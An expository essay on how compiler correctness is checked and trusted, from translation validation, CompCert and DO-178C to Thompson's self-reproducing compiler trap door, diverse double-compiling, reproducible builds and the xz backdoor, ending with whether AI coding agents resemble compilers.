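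Alive2 on its own does not check the machine code. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the machine code of 64-bit ARM processors, which run most phones. The team's tool translates the machine code back into LLVM's notation and then uses Alive2 to compare it with the original. The tool found 45 miscompilations, most of them when the team ran it on randomly generated or altered programs. Developers have fixed 39 of the 45.

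One of those faults would have been hard to find by running programs. The source function replaced one element in a row of 16, at a position the program calculated as it ran. LLVM's rules say that if the position is 16 or more, the resulting row is worthless, but no other data may be affected. The machine code wrote a byte at the row's starting address plus the position, so a position of 16 or more would overwrite unrelated memory. To expose the fault, a random test would have to use such a position and detect the damage elsewhere in memory. The repaired compiler keeps only the last four binary digits of the position, which always gives a number from 0 to 15.

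Larger functions are still hard to check. On a standard collection of demanding C and C++ programs, about 40 percent of the checks ran out of time. Berger and colleagues found no miscompilations in the rest.

### Proving the compiler itself

CompCert is a C compiler written mostly in Coq (now called Rocq), a *proof assistant*. People write proofs in Coq, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. CompCert's correctness proof guarantees that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a C program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code behaves the same way as the source code to an outside observer (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*).

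CompCert's guarantee doesn't cover programs whose behaviour is undefined under its own description of C. The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, but CompCert's developers defined it to wrap, so the theorem covers the safeguard on a full counter and CompCert has to keep it. The guarantee also ends at assembly code, which another program, usually part of GCC or LLVM, turns into machine code and joins together. Users must also trust the Coq kernel, the tools that turn Coq's notation into a runnable program, the formal descriptions of C and of each processor, and some unproved code at both ends of CompCert.

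Csmith's authors tested CompCert heavily, and found miscompilations only in the unproved code. One arose from this line:

```c
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the answer should be 1. CompCert compared the numbers as if they had no sign, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, and returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the *front end*, which reads the source code. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the improved version for about six years of processor time and found no more miscompilations. Le and colleagues later found some faults in the front end but none in the proved parts.

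Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs found in CompCert up to 2022. None was in the proved parts. Most were in the unproved code at the very end, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. In one case, CompCert printed the numbers for a rare multiplication instruction in the wrong order. Another bug, in the code that copies blocks of memory, produced wrong programs on four kinds of processor. Ordinary systematic testing could have caught such bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé observe that academic experts give more attention to deeper logical risks, such as errors in turning Coq's notation into a running program, although nobody has found a bug in that step that affected CompCert. Coq itself has had about one critical bug a year, but they think someone is very unlikely to hit one by accident and prove a false statement about a compiler without noticing.

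A wrong description of a processor can also be harmless until someone changes the compiler. For several processors, CompCert's developers had failed to list every register (a small store inside the processor) that certain instructions overwrite. This did no harm because CompCert never kept anything important in those registers. But a later developer could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct against the faulty list and shipped a compiler that produced wrong code.

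CompCert has not replaced GCC or LLVM, partly because it optimises less and supports fewer processors. The developers of Copilot, which generates C programs that monitor other systems and is unrelated to the AI assistant, built a tool to check those programs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) explains that the check still relies on Clang being correct. The developers had tried CompCert, but at the time it did not support many of their users' processors. They leave it to users to make sure their own compiler and settings do not change what the program does.

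### How long compiler bugs live, and who finds them

Sun and colleagues studied about 50,000 bugs that developers had fixed in GCC and LLVM by October 2015. Bugs took an average of 200 days from report to closure in GCC and 111 days in LLVM. *ClozeMaster* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 209 days for the Rust compiler, where some bugs took more than ten years.

These figures start when somebody reports a bug, so they leave out the time it went unnoticed in the compiler, which can be far longer. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) traces one GCC miscompilation to code that had been there since at least 2006. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports 25 miscompilations in the main compiler for Ethereum contracts, programs that can control large sums of money. Eight reached a released version and led to public security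 alerts. The two bugs that survived longest were of medium and low severity, and across the set, severity was unrelated to age. Routine testing had missed the bugs when they entered the code and was unlikely to catch them later.

It is harder to establish who reports compiler bugs, because reports based on researchers' random programs distort the record, though ordinary users probably still send in most reports. In *From Bug Reports to Workarounds*, He and Zhong tried to avoid this distortion by examining 219 code changes in which programmers cited a particular GCC or LLVM bug. About 23 percent concerned wrong machine code. Misleading warnings and refusals to compile valid programs were each more common. In about 61 percent of cases, the programmers worked around the bug by rewriting their own code. He and Zhong conclude that programmers identify most compiler bugs themselves, but their main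 evidence is that nearly half of the affected projects had no reports from users. Their sample also includes only bugs that somebody recognised, so it would miss a programmer who rewrote a function until it worked and never learned why.

Many bugs found by random testing may hardly matter in practice. The 2019 impact study compiled hundreds of Debian packages with faulty versions of LLVM. The faults often changed the machine code, but hardly any of the packages' own tests failed. This is reassuring for everyday software, but less so for software whose input an attacker can choose.

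AI has made it easier to search for compiler bugs. Earlier testing tools based on language models had found crashes in GCC and LLVM but no miscompilations. LegoFuzz, the tool that found the GCC bug from 2006, has a model write small pieces of code in advance, and an ordinary program then combines them into complete tests. ClozeMaster's developers took programs from old Rust bug reports, blanked out parts and had a model fill the gaps. Old bug reports are also useful without a model. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) turns them into rules for altering test programs, and compiler developers acknowledged 60 of the 65 bugs found this way. In a 72-hour run, *FeatureFuzz* (2026) produced 122 bug reports on GCC and LLVM, and developers have confirmed 106 of them.

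Repair has not sped up in the same way. Sun and colleagues saw unconfirmed bug reports accumulate at LLVM, and active members of the project told them that Apple had moved some developers to another language, Swift. Part of the diagnosis is now automated, but someone must still understand the faulty file well enough to fix it. A script can try older versions of the compiler to find the change that introduced a bug, and *Using a Sledgehammer to Crack a Nut?* (2025) shows that knowing this change helps to identify the faulty file.

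### When the compiler is right and the program is unsafe

All of these methods compare a compiler with the rules of the language, so they will pass a compiler that follows the rules and produces a dangerous program. A well-known case from 2009 concerned a Linux driver for virtual network connections. In slightly shortened form, it contained these lines:

```c
sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
  return POLLERR;
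```

The `if` statement checks whether the pointer `tun` is null (points to nothing). But the line above already uses the pointer to fetch a value, and using a null pointer is undefined behaviour. GCC could therefore assume that `tun` was not null and delete the check. This turned a mistake that should at worst have caused a crash into a way to take control of the machine. Linux's developers corrected the order of the lines and set an option that makes GCC keep such checks.

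Specialists have since automated part of this search. In 2013 Xi Wang and colleagues at MIT built a tool that finds code a compiler may discard because of undefined behaviour. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 of the bugs it found. Experts in arithmetic make these mistakes too. Yang and colleagues examined libraries meant to make C's arithmetic safe and found that several relied on undefined behaviour in their own checks.

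Cryptographic code can fail even when its source has no undefined behaviour. The branch that Clang put back into Kyber came from a step like this one, where `bit` is a secret 0 or 1:

```c
mask = -bit;
r = mask & 1665;
```

If the bit is 1, the mask is −1, which a processor stores as a row of ones, so the `&` operation returns 1665. If the bit is 0, the result is 0. Both cases use the same instructions and take the same time, which a plain "if the bit is 1, use 1665" would not guarantee. Clang turned the masked version back into a plain "if", and Purnal showed that the resulting delays were enough to recover a secret key in about ten minutes.

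No method described so far would have caught this. Csmith's checksums would match, and Alive2 would confirm the refinement, since the result is right for every input. CompCert's theorem does not cover running time either. Kyber's maintainers moved the step into a separate file so that Clang could no longer infer that the bit had only two possible values. This works only if the compiler does not optimise across files, as some build settings allow it to do.

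Cryptographers can find such jumps with Valgrind, the tool whose warnings led to Debian's weak keys, instead of searching by eye. They mark a secret key as uninitialized memory and run the program, and Valgrind reports each jump that depends on the key. It checks the machine code as it runs, so it catches jumps that the compiler added, but only for the compiler, settings and paths that the cryptographer tries. Someone must then read the instructions around each warning and decide whether the jump reveals anything. A proof can also cover timing if the specification includes it. In 2020 Gilles Barthe and colleagues proved that a modified version of CompCert preserves a program's protection against timing leaks.

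### Aircraft and reactors

In aviation, the amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure could cause. DO-178C defines five levels, and the strictest, Level A, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers of Level A software must test the compiled program against its requirements and show that the tests exercised every decision in the source code and every condition that can affect a decision.

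Even such thorough tests can miss machine code that has no counterpart in the source. A compiler might add a check on a position in a table, for example, or a loop that fills memory with zeros. DO-178C therefore requires developers to verify such code separately, but only at Level A. To find it, they commonly write a small sample of each construct that the project's coding rules allow, compile the samples with the project's exact settings and trace the instructions by hand. They seldom read the whole program. Heavy optimisation makes the tracing much harder, so many projects restrict it.

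Developers may also need to *qualify* a tool, which means gathering evidence that it does the job the project relies on it to do. DO-178C requires this when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies the tool's output. Most projects do not qualify their compiler, because they test the program it produces. Developers who wanted to skip reviewing Level A source code generated by a tool would have to qualify that tool.

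A companion document, DO-330, sets out five levels of rigour for doing this. The strictest applies to tools that could put an error into Level A software, and requires work comparable to developing Level A software. The lightest applies to tools that could at worst miss an error, such as one that measures how much of the code the tests exercised. The developers or users of such a tool must write down what it should do and show that it does this in the project's own setting. The approval covers that use on that project, so a new version or purpose requires another review of the evidence.

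This makes switching to a new compiler version expensive. Berger and colleagues say the best current practice for safety-critical projects is to keep one compiler version for a product's whole life. The developers don't expect it to be free of bugs, but they know its bugs and how to avoid them. Berger's team started its work on ARM code after a software architect at a large car manufacturer said he would rather follow LLVM's latest version.

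Framatome, which builds control systems for nuclear power stations, relies more on proof. Its engineers draw safety functions as diagrams of connected blocks, and a program turns the diagrams into C. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how a separate verifier then compares the C code with the diagram. It confirms that every block and connection has an exact counterpart and that the blocks run in the right order, so an adder that feeds a multiplier runs first. The verifier is not allowed to share any source code with the generator, because a fault common to both could hide an error. CompCert compiles the C code only after the verifier has approved it, and Framatome still tests the complete system.

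People also looked at the machine code in this project because it was slow. Berard and Kreckel found that CompCert handled long series of small memory copies badly. They joined neighbouring copies, which made the affected functions 1.64 times as fast on average, and proved the new steps correct. The change also moved most of the code for copying memory out of CompCert's trusted base, where Monniaux and Boulmé had found the bug that affected four kinds of processor. Framatome has not yet added the improvement to its production tools.

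### The people behind the tools

Far more people can carry out some of these methods than others. The numbers below are rough guesses, since nobody has counted. The best reference point is LLVM, which had hundreds of active contributors in 2021.

| Task | What a person must know | People able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Run a random tester and report a difference | Ordinary programming and patience | Hundreds of thousands |
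| Diagnose and repair a compiler bug | The compiler's stages, the language's rules, often some machine code | A few thousand |
| Build a translation validator for a major compiler | Logic, solvers and the exact meaning of the compiler's notation | Dozens, perhaps a hundred |
| Extend a verified compiler | Compilers and proof assistants | Perhaps a few hundred |
| Judge whether compiled code leaks a secret through timing | Cryptography, processors and machine code | Perhaps a thousand |
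| Trace machine code for Level A software | Machine code, the project's coding rules and DO-178C | A few thousand |

The group that builds these tools is small, and the same names recur. Eighteen people wrote the papers on Csmith, Orion, Alive2 and the ARM validator. John Regehr of the University of Utah co-wrote three of them, and Nuno Lopes co-wrote two. Zhendong Su co-wrote the Orion paper, the study of 50,000 bugs and the 2023 work on comparing a program's builds.

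Far more people can use the tools than could have built them. More than 900 entries in LLVM's issue tracker link to Alive2's website, where a developer can paste in two versions of a function and get back a proof or a counterexample. The developer can act on a counterexample without knowing how the solver found it, but must know what the function was supposed to do.

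## Can a deliberately altered compiler be detected, and by whom?

Random testing finds accidental compiler faults because they can show up in almost any program. Someone who alters a compiler on purpose can make it mistranslate one chosen program and translate all others correctly. Csmith, a random program generator, would have to produce that one program by chance. David A. Wheeler, who studied the problem for his 2009 doctorate at George Mason University, considered random testing extremely unlikely to find such a compiler.

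### A trap door that puts itself back

The idea came from the US Air Force. Between March 1972 and June 1973, two of its officers looked for weaknesses in Multics, a multi-user operating system that was probably the most secure then on sale. Their report, Karger and Schell (1974), *Multics Security Evaluation*, describes *trap doors*, hidden changes that let an intruder bypass a system's protections. An intruder could put one in the compiler for PL/I, the language used for most of Multics. The compiler was itself written in PL/I, so the altered compiler could recognise its own source code and reinsert the trap door whenever anyone recompiled it.

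This undermined a precaution the Air Force was relying on. Its contract for the Pentagon's Multics system required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to hand over the source code so that the customer could recompile everything. Recompiling removes a change made directly to the machine code, unless the compiler puts it back.

The two officers also planted a trap door in an ordinary Multics routine on the development system at MIT, to see what would happen. It was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon, as Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later*. Their 1974 report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, when the routine returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. To catch it, the auditors had to know how the routine should respond and consider a wrong response worth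 investigating.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about the compiler trap door and built one. He described it in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, published as Thompson (1984), *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He first uses a harmless example to show how a compiler can contain something that its source code does not.

C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add `\v` to a compiler that doesn't yet support it, somebody has to put the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compile it. Once that version is installed, the source can simply say that `\v` means `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates `\v` to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler still gets it from the one that compiled it.

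Thompson's alteration persisted in the same way. He changed the C compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. When it compiled the C compiler, it added both alterations to the new copy. He then restored the compiler's original source code, but anyone who compiled it with the altered compiler got another altered compiler.

A reviewer could read and understand every line of the compiler's and login program's source code and find nothing, because the change existed only in machine code. The reviewer would have to read the compiler's machine code, using a disassembler that nobody had altered. Wheeler writes that Thompson's demonstration altered the disassembler too, although the files Thompson later released contain no code for doing so.

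Those files became widely known through Cox (2023), *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. In March 2023, Thompson told an audience that he had been waiting since the lecture for somebody to ask for the code. Russ Cox, who had worked with him on the programming language Go, was the first to ask, that September. The alteration was 99 lines plus a 20-line script, dated June 1975. Cox had imagined something more complicated, deep inside the compiler, and was startled by how short it was.

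When Cox ran it on a simulator of that era's Unix, the compiler's *binary*, its machine-code file, grew from 10,724 bytes to 12,918. Anyone with a clean copy could have noticed that the altered one was a fifth larger, but a user with only the altered copy has nothing to compare it with.

### One byte too many

Another group at Bell Labs, PWB, noticed a much smaller difference. Thompson had arranged for the group to copy his altered compiler, then watched to see if they would find the change. In *Thompson trojan put into practice* (2021), he recalls that the compiler grew by one byte when PWB recompiled it, and by another byte the next time. When a compiler is repeatedly recompiled from the same source, the binary should soon stop changing. Thompson writes that the extra byte was a bug of his. The group experimented until they broke the part of the alteration that copied itself.

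It is unclear how much PWB understood. Thompson is not sure that they ever realised what was happening. Douglas McIlroy, his colleague at Bell Labs, remembers that they did find the Trojan horse, and was impressed because they had not been looking for one. A secondhand summary by thaliaarchi, *trusting trust*, says that they rebuilt the compiler from assembly language and broke the chain by accident. Cox points out that Unix then rounded binaries up to an even length, so the file must have grown by two bytes every second time rather than one byte every time. Wheeler's dissertation said that nobody ever detected the compiler, but he has since corrected this on his website.

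Noticing that a file has grown takes no knowledge of machine code, but the PWB group had to know that it should not grow and care about a single byte. They also compiled their own compiler, which few programmers do today. Fixing the problem took deeper skill, especially if they really did go back to assembly language.

They were also lucky that Thompson had made a mistake. The corrected version that Cox ran settles on a stable size after two rounds of compilation, as a clean compiler would. A carefully altered compiler would also pass the check that GCC's developers routinely run, in which GCC compiles itself repeatedly and the last two results must agree.

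### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler proposed a defense against this attack, called *diverse double-compiling*. The attack had been considered unbeatable, a view that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2006) summed up as "Everyone knows that there's no defense" when he introduced Wheeler's paper in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*. Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out, proved it and tried it on real compilers.

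The tester needs the suspect compiler's binary, its source code, and an independent compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where the supplier says that the suspect compiler was used to compile itself, the test has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare this second result with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

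The compiler produced in the first step will look nothing like the suspect binary, because different compilers choose different instructions, but it should behave the same way. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different machine code, but both versions print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is machine code. So if the suspect binary really came from its source code, it and the compiler from the first step should produce identical machine code from the same input.

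If the suspect binary contains Thompson's alteration, the results differ, because the suspect compiler was not used in steps one and two and could not have inserted anything. If the supplier built the compiler with an older version, the tester compiles the older version's source in the first step and the newer version's source in the second.

Wheeler used a program to check his proof of this argument. The proof assumes that the independent compiler handles every feature of C that the suspect compiler's source uses, including any nonstandard ones. The independent compiler may have bugs, or even hidden changes, as long as they don't affect how it compiles that source. The suspect compiler's source must describe a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. The tester must also have the right source and binary, and a computer and comparison program that nobody has tampered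 with.

A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source code. The source may still contain a trap door or an ordinary bug, so somebody has to read it. In 2016, for example, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting calls into their programs to report on how the programs ran. Wheeler notes that his method would not normally reveal this, because it compares a compiler with its source and not with what its users expect. The method does make reading the source worthwhile again, and far more people can read source code than machine code.

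A mismatch is harder to interpret. It shows that at least one assumption failed, but not which one.

### What it took to get a match

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the independent one, and the results did not match. In some places one version of tcc used six bytes for an instruction where the other used three. He traced this to a bug in how tcc handled 8-bit numbers, and then found that tcc's to-do list already mentioned it. The other difference came from ten-byte numbers stored in twelve bytes, where the last two bytes held arbitrary values. After he worked around both problems, the binaries were identical.

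Neither difference was caused by an attack. To test the method on an attack, Wheeler used two small compilers for the language Lisp, written by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately altered. Both translated an ordinary program correctly and could recompile themselves. The result of the double compilation matched the correct compiler but not the altered one, which exposed the alteration. The extra machine code in the altered compiler referred to the login program, which a compiler does not normally need to check for.

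GCC was the hardest compiler to test. Wheeler wanted to test the copy that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but after many attempts he found that Fedora had not recorded enough detail for anyone to rebuild that copy exactly. He built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 instead and used Intel's compiler as the independent one. He chose 3.0.4, an old version, partly because Intel's compiler could not easily handle several newer versions of GCC.

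The results still differed. GCC stored the name of the folder it was built in, so both builds had to use the same folder name. Wheeler then discovered that GCC's build process reused a library from an earlier stage, although its manual said that everything was recompiled. The finished compiler therefore contained code produced by two different compilers. Once he forced the build to recompile the library, every bit matched.

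The experiment showed that the method can work on a large, widely used compiler, but it did not show that anyone else's copy of GCC was free of deliberate alterations.

A program can do the comparison in a moment, but explaining a mismatch takes skill. Here it meant tracing a few wrong bytes back through machine code, the compiler's source and its build scripts. With GCC, Wheeler relied on help from a colleague, Aaron Hatcher. An ordinary user could rely on the published result after checking only that their own binary was identical to the one tested.

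### Has the trust only moved?

The method needs an independent compiler, which somebody could also have altered. In *Security in the 20-teens*, paulj (2010), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, objected that the method assumes access to at least one compiler that nobody has subverted. He suggested that Thompson's problem would hardly arise if you already had one. Another reader replied that the second compiler could be subverted too, as long as it was completely different from the first.

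Wheeler's method uses a second compiler to check the first, so an attacker has to alter both in a way that leads to exactly the same final binary. Earlier proposals replaced one trusted compiler with another, which didn't help if the replacement was altered. With Wheeler's method, the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack, repeat the test with several others, or write a slow, simple compiler and keep it secret. Cox adds that the tester doesn't have to know which compiler is suspect. If the results agree, either both are clean or both have been altered in the same way.

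This is a good answer to the charge that nothing has been gained, but some trust is still needed, and how much depends on how independent the compilers are. Wheeler accepted Intel's compiler as a check on GCC because a different organisation made it, and because Intel would have risked a serious copyright case if it had copied much of GCC's code. Someone has to make this sort of judgement about companies, licences and shared code, and knowing machine code doesn't help much with it.

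A later use of the method relied on compilers that were not fully independent. In *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler describes the first public application by anyone else that he knows of. To check the C compiler of GNU Mes, a small program meant as a safe starting point for building other software, developers built it on three different Linux distributions and got identical binaries. But each build started from a different major version of GCC, so an alteration old enough to be in all three versions might have gone undetected. The developers later added a test with tcc.

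Using more compilers also helps locate the problem. In a thesis at the University of Oslo, Skrimstad altered the Go compiler the way Thompson described and exposed the change by starting from three compilers. When two compilers disagree, either could be at fault, but a third may agree with one of them and leave the other as the odd one out.

Every compiler runs on a processor, which can also be altered. Thompson warned that a well-hidden change in *microcode*, the instructions inside a processor that control how it carries out machine code, would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler's method could in principle cover hardware, but it requires checking whether two things are identical, which is much harder for chips than for files. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor. The alteration could be as small as a single logic gate, and one employee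 at a chip factory could have made it.

The engineer Gabriel Somlo has tried to reduce this risk by building a computer on a reprogrammable chip, using open designs that the computer can rebuild from source. A chip manufacturer would have a harder time sabotaging such a computer because it doesn't know what the chip will be used for. The 2020 version ran at about 65 megahertz, far slower than an ordinary laptop.

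### Rebuilding what the supplier shipped

Most attackers can use simpler methods than Thompson's compiler, such as replacing a finished binary or breaking into the computer that builds it. A build is *reproducible* if the same source code, tools and settings always give exactly the same binary. Anyone can then detect this kind of tampering by rebuilding the program and comparing the result with the supplier's copy.

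Compiling the same source code twice can produce different binaries, because build tools often add the date, the user's name or a folder name to the binary, or process files in whatever order the disk supplies them. Cox ran into this with Thompson's compiler, where two copies differed at first only because each contained the name of its own source file.

Debian's volunteers have spent years removing such differences. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it, and blocks updates that make existing packages irreproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported at the time that independent rebuilds matched for more than 98 percent of packages on every type of processor. Debian may still grant some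 exceptions.

This is a big change from 2023, when Cox wrote that "approximately no one" checked whether distributed binaries matched their source. A service now rebuilds Debian's packages automatically from a record of the tools used to build each one. Users don't have to understand any of this, but packagers need to know why two builds differ, and somebody has to investigate when a package stops matching. A tool called diffoscope shows them where the files differ. Wheeler had to trace his differences without it and says he wishes he'd had it.

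A reproducible build protects only the step from source code to binary. Comparing rebuilds would not have caught the flaw that made Debian's keys predictable, since the faulty change was in the source and every rebuild would have included it. It would also have missed Thompson's compiler if everyone had rebuilt the login program with that same altered compiler. Diverse double-compiling is therefore still needed, and it depends on builds being reproducible.

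### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another way to avoid relying on an untrustworthy compiler is to rebuild the compiler through its earlier versions. Go's developers build each version of their compiler with an earlier one, so anyone can repeat the chain from Go 1.4, which was written in C. The developers used this method to verify a copy of Go distributed by Ubuntu, without using Ubuntu themselves. The chain still depends on the C compiler used to build Go 1.4.

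*Bootstrappable builds* go further back, to a program so small that a person can check it by hand. Fisher (2018), in *Bootstrapping a C compiler*, explains the idea with an imaginary project. Its first program, written directly in machine code, reads pairs of typed digits, such as "4d", and writes the byte that each pair stands for. The next program can then be written as readable text with comments. Each new program accepts slightly more convenient input than the last, until there is a C compiler.

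Since 2023 the Linux distribution GNU Guix has been able to build its software from a seed of 357 bytes. Written out as digits, the seed fills less than half a printed page, so a person who knows the processor's instructions could check it in an afternoon or so. Guix still needs an existing copy of Guile, a much larger program, to run the early steps. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau described a set of C tools that starts instead from a *shell*, the program that carries out typed commands on Unix-like systems. Several independent shells exist, so the first step could be repeated on different ones.

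Even with the small seed, someone still has to read everything built on top of it. The many later programs are all available as source code, but a trap door in any one could affect all the rest. One programmer who reviewed live-bootstrap, a project of this kind, wrote a simulator of an Intel-compatible processor as part of the work and presented the results at a hacker camp in the Netherlands in 2025. Very few people have the patience and knowledge to do that. But they can come from different generations and employers, and the seed changes so rarely that an old review remains useful.

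### Delphi, Xcode and xz

In 2009 a virus called Induc attacked Delphi, a system for writing Windows programs. It altered a library that Delphi's compiler adds to every program, so developers unknowingly passed the virus on to their customers. If a customer who also used Delphi ran an infected program, the virus altered the customer's copy too. The developers' own source code was clean. Analysts at antivirus companies found the virus by examining the machine code of finished programs. A developer could also have found a difference by compiling the same source on a clean computer, if the build was reproducible.

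In 2015, attackers circulated a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing iPhone apps. Many developers in China downloaded it from file-sharing sites because Apple's download was slow. The copy added hidden code to the apps they built, including the messaging app WeChat. The security company FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps were affected. Chinese developers reported the problem, and security researchers then analyzed the altered files. The developers who used the counterfeit could have detected it without that expertise by checking their copy for Apple's digital signature.

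Neither attack reproduced itself through the compiler's own source code as Thompson's did. The closest case on Wheeler's page is an anecdote from a programmer, Mike Stute, about a computer whose compiler a former graduate student had altered. Stute spent 15 days trying to change another program before he suspected the compiler. He and his colleagues then recompiled the compiler from its source, and the problem came back. Nobody else seems to have confirmed the story.

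The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression program, was inserted without altering a compiler. On some Linux systems, the software that handles remote logins loads xz's library. Someone using the name Jia Tan, who had contributed to xz for more than two years and become one of its maintainers, released two versions containing the backdoor in February and March of that year. Most of the hidden code was disguised as test data. The instructions that activated it during a build were in the release archive but missing from the public record of the source code, where reviewers would normally look.

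Reproducible builds would not have caught the xz backdoor, because anyone who rebuilt xz from the release archive would have got the same backdoor. Diverse double-compiling would not have caught it either, because the compiler had not been altered. Comparing the archive with the public source repository would have shown the extra instructions. But release archives usually contain some automatically generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

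Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by accident. He was measuring small changes in the database's speed and needed his computer to be otherwise idle. He noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login attempt that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. He used a tool that shows where a program spends its time and traced the delay to code in the xz library that the tool could not match to any named function. He also remembered some odd Valgrind warnings from a few weeks earlier.

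Richard Jones, who worked on Fedora, said afterwards that he and his colleagues had also seen the Valgrind warnings and had helped Jia Tan get rid of them, without knowing that the backdoor was the cause. Like Debian's maintainer in 2006, they knew how to read a Valgrind warning but treated it as a nuisance to be fixed. Freund had also noticed a second oddity, and he kept looking until he could explain both.

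He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before most stable Linux distributions had adopted the new versions. He wrote in the report that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer (someone who works out what a program does from its machine code). People with those skills then established within days that the backdoor let whoever held a particular secret key run commands on an affected computer.

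## Is an AI system a layer of the same kind as a compiler?

A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes a program, runs it, reads the errors and changes the code, over many steps and with little supervision. Some programmers expect people to stop reading the code these agents write, just as most programmers stopped reading machine code. Haldar made this argument in 2023 in *LLMs are compilers*, when AI tools mostly wrote short pieces of code. He described a language model as a compiler that translates English into a programming language. He wrote that good compilers had made skill at writing assembly language irrelevant, and that models would eventually become as reliable as compilers.

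Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, remembers older programmers who at first checked the assembly code their tools produced and gradually stopped. He expects teams to gradually stop checking source code too. They would write the specification, give the agents the context they need, and insist on tests, including some by a named person who is accountable for the result. Fabisevich (2026), in *Read The Code (Sometimes)*, quotes the developer Steven Troughton-Smith, who says more bluntly that "these agents are the new compilers".

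If an AI system is a layer of the same kind as a compiler, the history of compilers is fairly encouraging. Most programmers could stop reading code, and a few thousand specialists would build tools to check it. In *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, Haldar compares today's doubts about AI with the resistance that early compilers met. But FORTRAN's first customers mainly doubted that its programs would be fast enough, which they could check by timing them, whereas today's critics doubt that people who haven't read a program will know what it does.

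### Getting the same answer every time

Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks objects in *I still care about the code* (2025) that a compiler turns structured input into repeatable, predictable output, while a language model only infers plausible output. An essay from the htmx project, which makes a tool for building web pages, calls comparing the two a category error, partly for the same reason. Someone who asks an agent for the same program twice will usually get two different programs.

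Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unpredictable parts. A managed runtime, for instance, decides when to reclaim memory and which code to optimise as a program runs. He argues that programmers can handle an unpredictable model in the same way, with clear specifications and tests.

Repeatability is not what makes a compiler trustworthy. One version of GCC compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 as "true", and it made that mistake every time. A compiler that chose at random among correct translations would do no harm, and Das (2025) accepts that some optimisers already vary like this. Repeatability does help people check a compiler's output, because they can reproduce a fault or rebuild a program and compare the results. Users of an AI agent can get part of this benefit by saving the code it writes, which then behaves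 as consistently as any other program.

### What the request leaves open

Keles thinks the greater problem is that requests in English are incomplete. He imagines someone asking for a note-taking app from a model that never makes things up and always delivers a plausible program. A huge number of programs would fit that request, so the model has to choose how to store the notes, how to protect them and what to do when something goes wrong. The user may not discover these choices until much later.

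A C compiler also makes choices, such as where in the processor to keep a number, but the C standard limits them. When compilers removed the check for counter overflow, their developers could cite the rule that allowed it. English has no such standard, so when a request is vague enough, nobody can say whether the agent made a mistake.

Fabisevich describes how he and his wife Colleen, who doesn't program, had Claude build a tool to estimate when they could retire. Whatever figures they entered, even a simulated lottery win, the tool never gave a date before 2040. Colleen suggested asking the model what it had assumed. It listed 15 assumptions, one of which was that they wouldn't want to retire before 2040. They corrected this without looking at the code.

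Fabisevich concludes that understanding the problem often matters more than reading the code. But a date that doesn't move is easy to notice. They would probably have missed an assumption that shifted it by eight months, and they relied on the model to list all its assumptions. Fabisevich still often reads the code of the app he makes his living from.

### Which text people keep

Programmers keep their source code and can discard the machine code compiled from it. Das points out that when they use an agent, they usually keep the generated code and lose the prompt. Their next request then changes the generated code, which is like keeping a compiler's binary and editing it by hand. Whoever maintains the program later may have only that code as a record of what the program is supposed to do.

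Eline (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that compilers and language models also differ in how people can repair them. Developers can trace a compiler bug to particular lines of code and keep it from returning, but nobody can yet trace a language model's mistake to particular *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and correct only those. People can fix the program the model wrote, but the model may make the same mistake in the next one.

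### A specification with only one answer

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) shows what it would take to make the comparison accurate. In the language it describes, programmers write only the conditions a result must meet. An ordinary translation program turns these conditions into statements in Dafny, a language with a tool for checking proofs about programs. A language model then writes the code and the proofs, and Dafny's tool accepts or rejects them.

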